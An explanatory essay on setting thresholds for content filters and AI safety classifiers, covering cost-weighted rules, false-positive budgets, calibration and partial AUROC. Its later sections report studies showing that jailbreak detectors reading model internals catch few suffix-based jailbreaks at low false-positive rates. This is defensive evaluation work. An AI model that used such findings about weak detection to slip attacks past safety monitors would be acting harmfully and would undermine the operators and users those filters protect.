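Suppose S, the share of patients who have the condition, is 6%. A radiologist who diagnoses it in 7% of patients and misses it in another 1% has a detection rate of 83% and a false positive rate of 2.1%. A colleague who diagnoses it in 10% and misses it in another 2% has a detection rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 6.4%. The colleague does worse on both, and would for any possible value of S, because P (the share diagnosed) and m (the share missed) are both higher.

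Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases. Differences in threshold alone cannot explain this, because if all radiologists had the same skill, those who diagnosed more patients should have missed fewer cases.

The model used to estimate how much skill and thresholds each contributed to the variation in diagnoses assumes that a radiologist sees an imperfect signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal passes a threshold. Skill is the correlation between the signal and the true condition. In the fitted model, differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. Radiologists treated a missed case as worse than a false positive, so those with less skill sensibly used lower thresholds to avoid missing too many cases. Telling everyone to use the same threshold would therefore do less good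 than improving their skill.

The conclusion that skill varies depends on patients being comparable. If some radiologists regularly received harder cases, they could have had both more diagnoses and more misses without being less skilled. The conclusion also depends on the count of misses, which the study defined as pneumonia diagnosed on a return visit within ten days. Some patients with missed pneumonia recover without returning or go to a different hospital, and other patients develop pneumonia only after the X-ray. These errors do not bias the comparison if they happen equally often for every radiologist's patients. The 39% estimate requires more assumptions, including that the signal and the true condition have bell-shaped distributions, so it is less secure than the finding that skill differs at all.

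An operator who runs every content filter on the same items does not have to assume that the filters handled comparable cases. If only one filter can handle each item, for instance because the filter's response changes what the user sends next, the operator needs to assign items to filters at random.

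## Choosing a threshold

An operator picking a point on a filter's ROC curve has to decide how bad each type of error is, how many false positives users will tolerate, or how many flags reviewers can check. An operator who decides none of these and keeps the default still accepts a tradeoff, usually without knowing what it is.

### Pricing the two errors

Suppose an item with a given score has a probability p of being harmful. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive. The expected cost of passing it is p times the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

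p / (1 − p) > cost of a false positive / cost of a miss.

The left side is the odds that the item is harmful. By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the odds before anyone saw the score, base rate / (1 − base rate), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the score is among harmful items than among harmless ones. Rearranging gives the cost rule, which is to flag an item when

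likelihood ratio > β = [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss).

β is the same ratio as the ROC slope that decided between filters A and B. An appendix from the National Academies reaches the same condition by minimising the combined burden of both errors. In terms of the two bell curves, the best threshold is where they cross after each has been scaled by its group's share of the traffic and the cost of an error in that group.

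If harmless scores have a mean of 0, harmful scores have a mean of d′, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at score x is d′x − d′²/2. Setting this equal to ln β gives

best threshold = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′.

The unscaled curves cross at d′/2, so the best criterion c is (ln β)/d′.

### Why a weak filter should flag less

Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 100 false positives. Then β is 999/100, or about 10, and ln β is about 2.3. The table gives the best setting for each of four filters of different quality. The last column is the number of errors per million items, with each miss counted as 100 false positives.

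| d′ | Best c | False positive rate | Detection rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.25% | 4% | 99,000 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.6% | 44% | 71,700 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.2% | 77% | 34,900 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.5% | 92% | 12,700 |

The weakest filter has the lowest false positive rate, as it should, because few of its scores are high enough to be ten times as common among harmful items as among harmless ones. Flagging almost nothing is therefore justified, but it makes the filter nearly useless, since switching it off would cost 100,000. With a d′ of 2, flagging far more items is justified, and more of the flags are mistakes in total. With still better filters, the scores of harmful and harmless items overlap less, and the false positive rate falls again.

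The best strictness for a filter depends on its discrimination, although the two are separate measures. *Better Decisions through Science*, by Swets, Dawes and Monahan, treats making a diagnosis more accurate and keeping false alarms at a reasonable level as two separate methods, but an operator who installs a better classifier will usually need to change c as well. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, calls the best bias at each d′ the "line of optimal response" and measures how far the animals' choices fell from it. Operators could likewise measure how far a filter's threshold is from the best one for its d′.

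When β is below 1, a weak filter should flag more than a good one. If 1 item in 10 were harmful and a miss were still as bad as 100 false positives, β would be 0.09. At its best setting, a filter with a d′ of 1 would then flag 97% of harmless items, while one with a d′ of 3 would flag 24%. The less skilled radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more readily were following the same logic.

Comparing filters at their default thresholds can be misleading. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones. It was still the best choice under Hu's formula for weighing the two kinds of error when no more than 5% of content was harmful. If 5% of content is harmful and both errors are equally bad, OLMo misjudges about 12% of items,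 against 18% for Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate of the six. But flagging nothing would misjudge only 5%. OLmo does better than Qwen2.5-32B here because it flags little, and Qwen2.5-32B might well beat it with a higher threshold.

### Setting a false positive budget

An operator who can't quantify the harm of missing a harmful item may still know the highest false positive rate that users will accept. The Neyman-Pearson rule, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, is to catch as many harmful items as possible without exceeding that limit. It requires only a ranking of items and a sample of harmless ones. For a limit of 1%, the operator sorts the harmless items by score and sets the threshold so that 1% of them score above it.

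This simple version exceeded the false positive limit about half the time in a simulation by Tong, Feng and Li (2016), reported in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each from the two bell curves with a d′ of 2. In each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the harmless items. Only about half of these thresholds had a true false positive rate below 5%, because the highest scores in a sample are too low about as often as too high. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

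An operator can reduce the risk of exceeding a false positive budget α by choosing a somewhat higher threshold, such as the highest score among n harmless items. The true false positive rate then exceeds α only if all n items scored below the correct cutoff, which has a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping that probability at or below 5% takes at least 59 harmless items for a 5% budget, 299 for a 1% budget and 2,995 for a 0.1% budget.

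With more items than the minimum, the threshold can be lower. For a 1% budget and 1,000 harmless items, the same calculation allows 4 of them above the threshold instead of 10. On the curves with a d′ of 2, this lowers the detection rate from about 37% to about 28%. With 10,000 harmless items, it allows about 83 instead of 100, so the guarantee reduces detection much less when the sample is larger. The guarantee assumes that new items come from the same source as the sample, which may not be true of later traffic.

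A false-positive budget also implies how bad a miss is relative to a false positive, and that ratio depends on the filter. If 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, using all of a 1% budget is optimal for a filter with a d′ of 2 when a miss is as bad as 70 false positives, and for a filter with a d′ of 1 when a miss is as bad as 161. If a miss is as bad as 100 false positives, the weaker filter would do more harm at 1% than if it were switched off, because out of a million items it would block 9,990 harmless ones to catch 92 harmful ones. It is therefore safer to treat the budget as a maximum than to aim to use all of it.

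### Flagging what reviewers can check

If people check every flag, the number of reviewers limits how many items the filter can usefully flag. The capacity rule sends reviewers the highest-scoring items until their time runs out. It doesn't require labels, weights for different kinds of error, or probabilities.

Suppose reviewers can check 2,000 items per million and the filter has a d′ of 2. The threshold is then about 2.9, at which the filter catches 18% of harmful items. The lowest-scoring item that reaches a reviewer has about a 1 in 23 chance of being harmful, so the operator is acting as if a miss were only 22 times as bad as a false positive. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the filter would flag about 16,000 items per million, so an operator who believes in that ratio has a strong case for hiring more reviewers.

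The rule of sending reviewers a fixed number of items works badly when traffic changes. If harmful posts became five times as common, the reviewers would still see 2,000 items, and most of the additional harmful posts would get through. On a quiet day, they would spend their time on items that hardly need checking.

Another way to use limited reviewers is to give them the items that the model is least sure about. Hu did this with the least confident half of each model's verdicts. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate was 13.6% overall and 4.4% on the remaining half. For OLMo-2-7B, it was 32.2% overall and 24.7% on the remaining half. The benefit depends on whether a model is less confident when it is wrong.

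Sending reviewers the least confident verdicts means sending them items with a probability of harm near 50%, which makes sense only if a miss and a false positive are equally bad. If a miss is as bad as 100 false positives, an item with a 1% chance of being harmful is the hardest to decide, because flagging it and passing it are about equally bad in expectation. Reviewers help more with that item than with one that has a 60% chance of being harmful, which the filter should clearly flag.

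### The costs that default thresholds assume

The cost rule also works in reverse. Any threshold is best for some ratio of costs, so an operator can calculate that ratio and judge whether it is reasonable. The table gives these ratios for the filter with a d′ of 2 when 1 item in 1,000 is harmful.

| Threshold rule | Cost of a miss it assumes, in false positives | False positive rate | Detection rate |
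|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm above 0.5 | 1 | 0.0004% | 0.7% |
| Best F1 | about 14.5 | 0.1% | 13% |
| Best Youden's J | 999 | 16% | 84% |
| Lowest score of 100 known harmful items | roughly 20,000 | about 70% | about 99% |

A threshold of 0.5 treats a miss and a false positive as equally bad. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that standard learning methods use it implicitly because they are designed to maximize accuracy. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, describes its default of 0.5 as "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares safety classifiers at 0.5, on the grounds that an operator often doesn't know the base rate needed to tune a threshold. That is a fair reason not to tune the threshold to each test set, but it doesn't make 0.5 a sensible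 setting for live traffic.

The meaning of a 0.5 threshold also depends on the data behind the probabilities. If the probabilities are correct for a test set that is half harmful, β equals 1 at that threshold. On traffic with 1 harmful item in 1,000, the same threshold is the right choice only if a miss is as bad as 999 false positives.

If a classifier's probabilities are correct, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 the classifier can reach, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. The threshold is therefore never above 0.5. Using it means counting one miss as equal to (2 − F1)/F1 false positives, where F1 is that best score. One miss equals 1.5 false positives for a filter with a best F1 of 0.8, and 9 for a filter with a best F1 of 0.2. Misses therefore count for less as the filter improves, even though each one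 does the same harm.

Two further results make best F1 a risky rule for a filter. First, whether the filter flags an item depends on the other items in the batch. It flags an item with a 10% chance of being harmful if that item is the most suspicious one, but not if the batch is large and all the others have a 50% chance. Second, if a classifier has learned nothing and gives every item the same probability, flagging everything maximises expected F1. An operator who tunes a separate threshold for each category by F1 could therefore end up flagging the most content in rare categories that the filter can't recognise at all. Under the cost rule with a β of 10, the filter would flag nothing in those categories.

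When a filter's probabilities are correct, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half of that F1. This can also be used to check the probabilities. Flagging everything on a balanced test gives an F1 of 0.67, so with correct probabilities the best threshold there is at least 0.33. LlamaGuard-3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B did best at thresholds around 0.1 on a mostly balanced benchmark, so many of their scores must have been too low.

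Choosing the threshold that maximises Youden's J can give a very different result from setting it at the lowest score of any known harmful item. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied both rules to three classifiers they had trained, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. The false positive rates below are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Classifier | Threshold by Youden's J | Detection rate | False positive rate | Lowest harmful score | False positive rate there |
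|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 6% | 0.13 | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 25% | 0.15 | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 3% | 0.80 | 3% |

With BERT, catching the last 14 harmful items meant flagging 53 more harmless ones. Kezins and colleagues call the lower threshold a zero-miss guarantee on the observed data, but it offers little protection beyond those 100 items. Their larger collection of 10,000 harmful items included some with scores between 0.002 and 0.070, below both thresholds for all three classifiers. As a tester collects more harmful examples, the lowest score can only fall, so the rule makes the filter stricter. A single harmless item mislabeled as harmful could also set the threshold for all traffic.

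### When a score is not a probability

A filter's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the items that it gives a probability of 0.3 are harmful. With calibrated probabilities, the cost rule reduces to a single threshold:

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss).

If a miss costs 100 false positives, the operator flags everything with a probability above 1/101, or about 1%.

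A classifier can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated, because discrimination depends only on the order of the scores. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups verdicts by the model's confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of correct verdicts. Lek and colleagues compared 13 safety classifiers on seven benchmarks that the models had not trained on. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best average AUPRC, at 94.1 out of 100, but an ECE of 0.138. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built, had a slightly lower AUPRC of 92.7 and the lowest ECE, 0.0875. Qwen3Guard also made more mistakes than LLaDA-Guard with a confidence above 90%.

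Calibration varied widely between the benchmarks behind these averages. Qwen3Guard's ECE was 0.03 on one set of responses and 0.27 on OpenAI's moderation data, so good calibration in one test is weak evidence of good calibration in another. It is also weak evidence of good discrimination, the ability to separate harmful items from harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B missed more than half of the harmful items in Hu's tests, yet it had a lower ECE than four of the other five general-purpose models.

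All six of those models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every verdict by one number, the temperature, chosen on labelled data. The arithmetic is the same as for the temperature setting in word choice, but the verdicts are not sampled at random, so the scores keep their order. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. At a temperature of 9.0, a stated confidence of 99.9% becomes 68%.

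Overconfidence does the most damage at thresholds far from 0.5. If an operator sets a threshold of 1/101 on a model that needs a temperature of 2.7, items at that threshold actually have a 15% chance of being harmful, so the filter behaves as if a miss were as bad as 5.5 false positives instead of 100. Low thresholds are also hard to check. To confirm that items scored at 1% are harmful between 0.8% and 1.2% of the time, a tester would need about 9,500 labelled items with scores near 1%, several times the size of Hu's whole benchmark.

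Probabilities from a balanced test need another correction before you apply the cost rule. Elkan's formula for changing the base rate amounts to multiplying the odds of harm by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. A probability of 0.9 on balanced data means odds of 9 to 1. If 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, the odds become 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. This assumes that the proportions of harmful and harmless items change but the items within each group look the same as before.

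With enough labelled data, an operator can calculate the total loss from errors at every threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest loss, without using probabilities. Elkan recommends this method for classifiers that rank items well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The budget and capacity rules don't need calibrated probabilities either, because they depend only on the order of the scores.

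### Different thresholds for different harms and people

An error can do more harm on one item than on another. Elkan gives the example of a bank that decides whether to approve card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, plus the 2% fee it would have earned. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud, while approving it loses the full amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, but a $5,000 payment if the chance is above 2.3%.

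Content filters can likewise have a threshold for each category of harm. Insults and instructions for making a weapon differ both in how much damage a miss does and in how often they occur. If one category makes up 1 item in 1,000 and a miss is as bad as 100 false positives, β is about 10. If another makes up 1 item in 100,000 and a miss is as bad as 10,000 false positives, β is also about 10. If the classifiers are equally good, a harm that is a hundred times worse and a hundred times rarer therefore justifies the same false positive rate. Operators who don't want to weigh misses against false positives can give each category its own error limit. Tong and colleagues suggest a similar method for tumours, which limits missed cases of the most dangerous type first and then of the less dangerous one.

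The two errors also affect different people. A false positive silences the person who wrote the post, while a miss harms people who had no part in the exchange. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a statement by someone who had found it hard but freeing to come out to their parents, and OLMo-2-7B passed a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. An operator who counts only lost customers and bad publicity may give both groups too little weight.

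Separate thresholds for groups of users can correct for a filter that gives one group's posts lower scores overall, but not for one that is worse at telling that group's harmful posts from its harmless ones. Suppose a filter has a d′ of 3 for posts in one dialect and 2 for posts in another. With a false positive rate of 1% for both, it catches 75% of harmful posts in the first dialect and 37% in the second. To catch 75% in both, it would have to flag 9% of the harmless posts in the second dialect.

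Applying the cost rule to each group separately can be unfair in another way. If 1 post in 200 were harmful in one group and 1 in 1,000 in another, with the same costs as before and a d′ of 2 for both, the rule would flag 9% of harmless posts in the first group and 1.6% in the second. Harmless users in the first group would be blocked more than five times as often as those in the second because of what other members of their group had posted. The rule minimises total cost regardless of how that cost is shared.

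### Harms that are hard to price

The main objection to the cost rule is that nobody can say how many wrongly blocked messages are as bad as one abused child or one attack with a biological weapon. For such rare harms the base rate is also a guess, and small changes in these guesses can matter a great deal. Suppose 1 message in 10 million is part of a serious plot and the filter has a d′ of 3. If a miss is as bad as 100,000 false positives, the filter should flag 0.12% of harmless messages. If a miss is as bad as 100 million false positives, the filter should flag 23% of them, so someone could defend almost any threshold by changing how bad they assume a miss to be.

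One reply to those who refuse to weigh misses against false alarms is that every threshold already implies a ratio between the harms of the two. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, notes that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio behind their choices, or are unaware of it. This makes it unclear whether the ratio matches the values of the people affected. Publishing the implied ratio would let them object to it. That is a good reason for openness, but publishing the ratio doesn't establish what it should be, and the implied ratio is only as reliable as the estimated base rate.

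Another reply is to limit the miss rate directly. Tong and colleagues did this with data on state-led mass killings, which began in the following year in only 60 of 6,365 cases. They suggested that forecasters willing to raise a false alarm in up to 40% of the other cases could aim to miss no more than 20% of the killings, with 90% confidence. This doesn't require deciding how many false alarms a life is worth, although choosing 20% over 10% is still a judgment about the two errors. A bigger problem is the lack of examples. The method reserves half of the 60 cases for setting the threshold, and with 30 cases it can't guarantee a miss rate below about 7%, however good the classifier is. It can guarantee almost nothing for a harm that has happened only once or twice.

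An operator can also work with a range of estimates for how many false positives are as bad as one miss. If one filter does the least total harm across the whole range, the choice of filter doesn't depend on the exact estimate, even though the threshold does. To set the threshold, the operator should average the estimates, not the thresholds that each would justify. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, showed that the two methods give different answers. With 1 harmful item in 1,000 and a d′ of 2, suppose a miss is equally likely to be as bad as 10 or 190 false positives. The average is 100, which gives a threshold of 2.15 and a detection rate of 44%. Averaging the two thresholds gives 2.57 and a detection rate of only 29%. Lynn and colleagues also expect people who dislike risk to shift their threshold to avoid the error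 whose harm is less predictable. An operator worried about a rare disaster would therefore use a stricter filter than the average harm alone would justify.

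## Whether a chosen threshold holds on real traffic

A threshold that stays within its false positive limit on a test set can far exceed it on real traffic. The detection rate can also drop sharply while the false positive rate stays the same. Ordinary test results often show neither problem, especially at the very low false positive rates that busy services need.

### Why busy services need very low rates

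If a chat service handles 10 million harmless messages a day, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% blocks 100,000 of them. At a rate of 0.1%, it still blocks 10,000.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates what share of alarms would be real in a system that watches a computer network for break-ins. In its example, a small site logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the system raises about one false alarm a day. Two-thirds of its alarms are real if it catches every intrusion, and 58% if it catches 70% of them. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and at most 2% of its alarms are real. Several of the systems whose published results Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for this site, though a few came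 close to what it needed.

Axelsson expected the person checking the alarms to start ignoring them. Research on operators of power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a warning system if half its alarms were false, but nobody had run such experiments in computer security. When a filter blocks automatically, its mistakes affect users rather than an operator, and the number of mistakes grows with the traffic.

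### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

AUROC depends little on performance at such low false positive rates. Rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the width of the ROC graph, so performance there can change the area by at most 0.01. A filter that caught nothing until its false positive rate reached 1%, and everything after that, would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

The usual alternative is to report the detection rate at a fixed low false positive rate. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) made an influential case for this measure in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They studied attacks that score an example and apply a threshold, as a filter does, to guess whether the example was in a model's training data. One simple attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but it identified no training examples at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It did no better than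 chance at any false positive rate below 20%.

Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting detection at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which stretch out its low end. The 2005 spam track had already reported the share of spam missed at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and Carlini and colleagues note that many areas of computer security already designed their methods around low rates. In research on these privacy attacks, *LeakBoost* (2026) now describes measuring performance at low rates as conventional.

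Part of their argument does not apply to content filters. A privacy attack succeeds if it confidently identifies even a few people, but a filter that confidently caught only a few harmful messages would fail. Filters need low false positive rates because harmless items are so numerous, and a good filter must still catch most of the harmful ones at that rate.

### Partial AUROC

Another option is to measure only the part of the area under the ROC curve that matters. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, developed this measure, now called partial AUROC, for comparing medical tests. For false positive rates from 0 to β, a perfect filter has an area of β, and a filter that guesses has an area of β²/2. Since these values depend on β, the software package *pROC* offers McClish's rescaling:

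rescaled partial AUROC = ½ [1 + (area − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)].

A perfect filter then gets 1 and a guessing filter gets 0.5, whatever the range.

Filters A and B from the ten-message example both have an AUROC of 0.80. Between false positive rates of 0 and 20%, filter A catches 40% of harmful messages, which gives an area of 0.08 and a rescaled value of 0.67. Filter B catches no harmful messages until it has flagged a harmless one, so its area is 0 and its rescaled value is 0.44, worse than guessing. But at a false positive rate of exactly 20%, filter B catches more than filter A.

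McClish's data on brain scans, read with and without the patient's history, showed the same kind of conflict. According to *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, the two ROC curves differed significantly at a false positive rate of 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

Partial AUROC is therefore most useful when the budget is still undecided, or when a developer compares filters for customers with different budgets. *LeakBoost* argues that averaging over a range also makes the measure more stable. However, *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial areas can lack statistical power and depend strongly on the chosen range. Anyone who uses the measure should choose the range before seeing the results.

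### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied filters that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity instead of in the text of the prompt. They tested four of these detectors:

- MTK compares a prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would change if it trained on the prompt.
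- HiddenDetect looks for internal signals related to refusal.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations.

The baseline was windowed perplexity, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The tests covered all five methods on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using twelve families of published jailbreaks.

They first set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the false positive rate on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users.

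| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Only HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed within the 5% budget. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded it.

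A threshold set on 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance, but chance would rarely push the true rate above about 9%, and most of the combinations exceeded that. MTK also did better when Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, so the main cause was the kind of prompt rather than the number. Dolly's tidy instructions got lower scores than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low. Another cause of the low scores from MTK and the probe was that their harmless reference data included other Dolly prompts.

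The low threshold also made detection look better than it would be at the intended false positive rate. On Llama-2, MTK with the threshold from Dolly caught an average of 96.5% of jailbreaks across the twelve families, but it flagged almost a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. When the threshold came from ToxicChat instead, the false positive rate fell to 5.4% and average detection fell to 57%. The scores were the same in both cases, so both drops came only from the stricter threshold.

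### High AUROC with almost no detection

The average of 57% covers large differences between attack families. One family consists of harmful requests with a specially constructed suffix. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for this family but caught only 1 of 500 prompts (0.2%) at the recalibrated threshold, where the realised false positive rate was 3.2%. If the scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would have meant a detection rate of about 55% at that false positive rate.

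As an extreme example, suppose every attack in a family gets the same score, higher than the scores of 91.8% of harmless prompts. The AUROC is then 0.918. The filter catches none of the attacks if its false positive rate is set below 8.2%, and all of them if the rate is set higher.

The results for the same family on Llama-2 were similar. MTK caught 11.4% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. On the 500 harmless prompts, the difference between those rates is 11 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for a rate of 5.4% measured on 500 prompts runs from about 3.6% to 7.8%. That is too wide to show whether a detector with a true false positive rate of 5.4% would catch a tenth of the attacks or all of them.

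The original attack prompts all contained the same underlying request, which could explain why their scores were so close together, so Tehabsim and colleagues built another set with 850 different requests. MTK still detected only 11.2% of these attacks on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. It caught more than 93% of the same requests on both models when the suffixes were removed.

A budget of 1% left all the detectors much weaker. The table gives average results over the twelve families on Llama-3.

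| Detector | AUROC | Detection, 5% budget | Detection, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74% | 17% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 65% | 20% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68% | 42% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23% | 16% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 9% | 1% |

MTK had the highest AUROC and the best detection rate at a 5% budget, but at 1% the probe's detection rate was more than twice MTK's. At 1%, MTK was barely ahead of windowed perplexity, whose AUROC was not far above chance. Windowed perplexity caught every prompt in the suffix family, which accounts for about half of its 16% detection rate, and did poorly on most other families. The probe's 41.6% on Llama-3 was the highest average detection rate that any of the four internal detectors reached on any model at a 1% budget.

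*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that similar AUROCs can come with very different detection rates at a low false positive rate. One standard method it tested, which learns only from safe examples and flags whatever looks unusual, had an AUROC of 0.829 on one model and 0.841 on another. At a false positive rate of 5%, the method caught 69% of harmful items on the first model and 19% on the second.

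### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

Tehabsim and colleagues attribute low detection rates to two kinds of failure. In a ranking failure, the detector doesn't score attacks above harmless prompts. On Llama-3, for example, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 for the suffix family, so it almost always gave the attack the lower score. In an operating-point failure, the attacks score higher than most harmless prompts but not high enough to pass the threshold the budget requires. MTK had this kind of failure on the same family and model.

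The distinction helps a developer see how far a detector is from working. MTK might have worked with a slightly higher limit on false positives, but HiddenDetect would have had to flag nearly all harmless prompts. Still, "operating-point failure" can wrongly suggest that the threshold was misplaced. If users will accept at most 5% false positives, the threshold is already as low as it can go. The detector needs better scores, because it discriminates badly in the only part of its ROC curve that the operator can use.

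Improving detection of one attack family can worsen detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with examples resembling the suffix attacks, then set the threshold again. On Llama-3, detection of the suffix family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the suffix family fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Randomly redrawing the reference prompts could also move detection of the suffix family on Mistral anywhere from 0% to 100%. A single published detection rate for such a detector may therefore depend heavily on which reference prompts its developers used.

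The study is good evidence that these detectors need testing on real users' prompts and on each attack family separately, but weaker evidence about how much protection a current commercial service has. The models were small and came out in 2023 and 2024, and some detectors were adaptations of the original software. ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate the traffic of any particular service, and an automatic system assigned WildChat's "harmless" labels.

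Some of the detection rates are also imprecise. One family had only 19 prompts, and catching 10 of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 76%. That family counts as much in the averages as families with 500 prompts. The study also counted attack prompts, not the harm they caused. The researchers examined 40 responses that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, and only 3 contained harmful information that someone could act on, so a missed prompt often did no damage.

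### How many harmless items a test needs

If a filter flags none of n harmless items, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For example, if a filter flags none of 1,000 harmless prompts, we can say with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 0.3%.

When a test produces some false positives, an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count. In Unit 42's test, Platform 1's input filter blocked 1 of 1,000 benign prompts, and Platform 2's blocked 6 of the same 1,000.

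| Benign prompts blocked, of 1,000 | Measured rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.22% to 1.3% |

The test gives only weak evidence that Platform 1 had the lower false positive rate. The intervals overlap, but there can still be a clear difference when they do, especially if both filters check the same items. A sharper test uses only the prompts that one platform blocked and the other passed. If Platform 1's mistake was not among Platform 2's six, these prompts split six to one, and seven fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 12.5% of the time. If both platforms blocked that prompt, the split is five to none, which five tosses would produce 6.25% of the time. Neither result meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

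The uncertainty also affects any measure calculated from the rates. Platform 1's d′ of 3.2 could be anywhere from 2.6 to 4.1 because of the uncertainty in its false positive rate alone. Platform 2's d′ of 3.9 is within that range, and Platform 3's d′ of 2.6 is at its lower end.

Estimating a false positive rate to within about a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 100 false positives. That means testing 10,000 harmless items if the rate is 1%, and 100,000 if it is 0.1%. The items also need to be independent. A thousand prompts from ten users who each repeat the same template contain much less information than a thousand prompts from different people.

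Measuring the rate at a fixed threshold is one problem, and setting a threshold that meets a target rate is another. Chen and colleagues give a bound for a threshold that flags a share q of m harmless calibration items. With probability at least 1 − δ,

FPR ≤ q + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. A margin of half a percentage point then requires 3.69 / (2 × 0.005²), or about 74,000 harmless items. With 1,000 items, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the bound guarantees only that a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless items will flag no more than 5.3% of them.

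This bound is far more cautious than necessary at low rates. It comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers every possible threshold at once with the same margin, so the margin must be wide enough for a threshold that flags half of all items, where chance variation is greatest. The standard error of a measured rate F is √(F(1 − F)/m), which at 1% is a fifth of what it is at 50%. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) calls bounds of this type unusable at very low and very high false positive rates for this reason.

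About 2,000 harmless items are enough to be 95% confident that a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate has a true rate no higher than 1.5%. This figure comes from an exact binomial calculation, which takes the low rate into account. *MEMSAD* (2026), a study of detectors for poisoned data in AI agents' memory, also used the exact interval because a general bound was too loose when the rate was close to zero.

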